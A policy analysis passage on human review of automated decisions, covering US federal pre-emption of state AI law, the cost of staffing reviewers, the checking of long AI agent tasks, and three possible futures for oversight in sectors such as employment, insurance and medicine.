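GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) described a June draft in Congress that would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. The leading bill now is the FRONTIER Act, from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. It would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, but it expressly preserves state rules for those who deploy or use AI. SB 947 binds employers as users of software, so it would almost certainly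 survive. Trahan now wants to go further and let states keep any law stricter than the federal one.

The November elections made a broad override less likely, but a federal duty of human review could still be blocked. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a presidential veto takes 290 and 67 votes if everyone votes. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomes the new Congress as a chance for light regulation. Crowell & Moring (2026), in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, expects Democrats to press for laws on workers' welfare and civil rights, but calls their scope and timing uncertain.

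The requirement is more likely to spread through the states. Democrats will hold 30 governorships and have taken full control of six more states, and Lau and colleagues think states may move faster than Congress. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) also predicts more state enforcement. But voters may not consider human review a priority. In an exit poll, 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, but the question combined the two, and the ballot measures that passed restricted data centres.

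Opposition to a federal override of state AI rules crosses party lines. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that the Utah Republican Doug Fiefia objected at a panel to a three-year override because "three years is a lifetime in AI". Matt Schruers, who heads a technology industry association, replied that conflicting state rules cost small businesses most. His point is fair for products sold nationwide but weaker for dismissals, since employment law already differs from state to state.

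### What review costs

Suppose an insurer's software makes 10,000 decisions a day, and each reviewer works eight hours without a break. The number of reviewers needed depends almost entirely on how long a reviewer spends on each decision.

| Arrangement | Decisions reviewed per day | Full-time reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Ten minutes on every decision | 10,000 | 208 |
| Ten seconds on every decision | 10,000 | 3.5 |
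| Ten minutes on a random 5% | 500 | 10 |
| Ten minutes on the 300 most serious | 300 | 6 |

At 1.2 seconds per review, the average for Cigna's doctors, the insurer would need less than half of one person's time. If a reviewer costs $40 an hour, a ten-minute review costs $6.67 and a ten-second one costs 11 cents, so a company that rushes saves about $6.56 per decision. With a $500 penalty, the amount in SB 947, rushing still saves money unless the authorities catch more than about one shallow review in 76, which few labour inspectorates could manage.

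Reviewing a random sample and reviewing the most serious cases, the last two rows of the table, both cost far less than full review and still leave reviewers time to read each file. The random sample measures how often the software is wrong, and the review of serious cases protects the people with most to lose. An insurer could do both with about 16 reviewers.

Employers who say they can't afford to review dismissals properly are unconvincing. The retailer in the earlier example dismissed 1,000 people a year, so spending a full hour on each case would take 1,000 hours, or a little more than half of one full-time job. But the same complaint is quite reasonable for job applications or small insurance claims.

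### Reviewing a day of machine work

These calculations assume short decisions. AI agents increasingly produce work that would take a person a day or more, and a reviewer can't read that in ten minutes. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest time horizons measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. On METR's largely software tasks, the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

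METR found the models weaker at judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), when models had to design new tests of AI, METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Deciding whether an employee deserves a warning is probably closer to those tasks than to fixing code.

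Everyday company work is also messier than test tasks. OpenAI estimates that its agents complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates that AI reaches 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. These figures are compatible with METR's, which are based on tidier tasks and a 50% threshold. But Naam's are more useful to a manager, who would want better than even odds before relying on an agent's work.

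Suppose an agent takes on three-hour tasks and succeeds 46% of the time, and a reviewer spots every failure and redoes those tasks herself. If each check takes 30 minutes, she spends about 2.1 hours per task on average and saves almost an hour. If each check takes 90 minutes, she spends about 3.1 hours, which is longer than doing the task herself. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that work which looks finished can need substantial correction, so the longer check is plausible. This calculation somewhat understates the agent's value, because a failed attempt often contains something she can use.

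If the agent's success rate rises to 90% and the check still takes 90 minutes, she spends 1.8 hours per task, 83% of it on checking. Better software therefore makes review take up most of the remaining time, even though reviewers find the fewest mistakes at that point. Managers will want to cut the review, and they will often have a reasonable argument for doing so.

The review changes too. If an agent spent a night checking a year of expense claims and proposed eight disciplinary cases, a manager who checked only the figures would miss the most important choice, which is whom to accuse. She would also need the agent's log, the rule it used to flag claims as suspicious, and a sample of the claims it passed over. That is closer to an audit than to approving a decision, although each of the eight employees should still get a hearing.

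### Three courses

Oversight could develop in three directions, and different sectors will probably take different ones. The last column is a judgement.

| Course | Early signs | Sectors that lean this way |
|---|---|---|
| A person properly reviews each serious decision | Italy voids dismissals that no person decided, and the Ninth Circuit expects lawyers to read every case they cite | Dismissals, closure of platform accounts, court filings, high-risk prescriptions |
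| Sampling and audit replace individual review | Utah's pilots plan to move from checking every prescription to checking a share, and English solicitors may sample routine work | Repeat prescriptions, small debt claims, shift scheduling, long tasks by AI agents |
| A person signs but examines little | Some employers wrongly believed that their recruitment tools only supported human decisions | Recruitment, small insurance claims, other cheap decisions in large numbers |

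Individual review has the best prospects where decisions are few, the harm is serious and somebody outside the organisation can expose a careless check. A judge can look up a citation, and a dismissed worker in Italy can ask a court for her job back. The clearest sign that individual review was prevailing would be a run of rulings overturning decisions because the reviewer had not really decided anything. If Italian courts instead accept a supervisor's signature and complete paperwork, review under even the strongest of the new workplace laws will gradually become a formality.

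Sampling and audit need an auditor whom the audited company can't control. Such auditors are still rare, even for the most powerful AI systems. Mother Jones reports that requirements for independent audits are slowly taking shape, but that groups such as METR get access at the companies' discretion and are much less independent than bank examiners. An employer's scoring tool attracts much less attention than a frontier model, so its audits could be weaker still. The annual assessments Adams-Prassl proposes would be a start, and a law requiring employers to publish their error rates would be a strong sign of a move toward sampling and audit.

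Formal sign-off can become the norm without any legislator choosing it. Bauer points out that Article 14 of the AI Act calls for a human who can override the system, but a regulator can see only that the company appointed and trained someone. Companies will naturally produce the evidence that regulators can see. Where case volumes are high and penalties are low, formal sign-off is the most likely outcome unless regulators start to ask how long reviewers spend on each case and how often they change the result.

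Several professions will probably have people review every decision in some tasks and only a sample in others. A law firm might read every authority cited in a court filing but only a sample of its demand letters, while a hospital might have a doctor approve each new prescription for a blood thinner but only audit renewals of blood pressure tablets. Recruitment is harder to divide this way because rejected applicants rarely learn enough to complain, and employers rarely find out that they turned away a better candidate.
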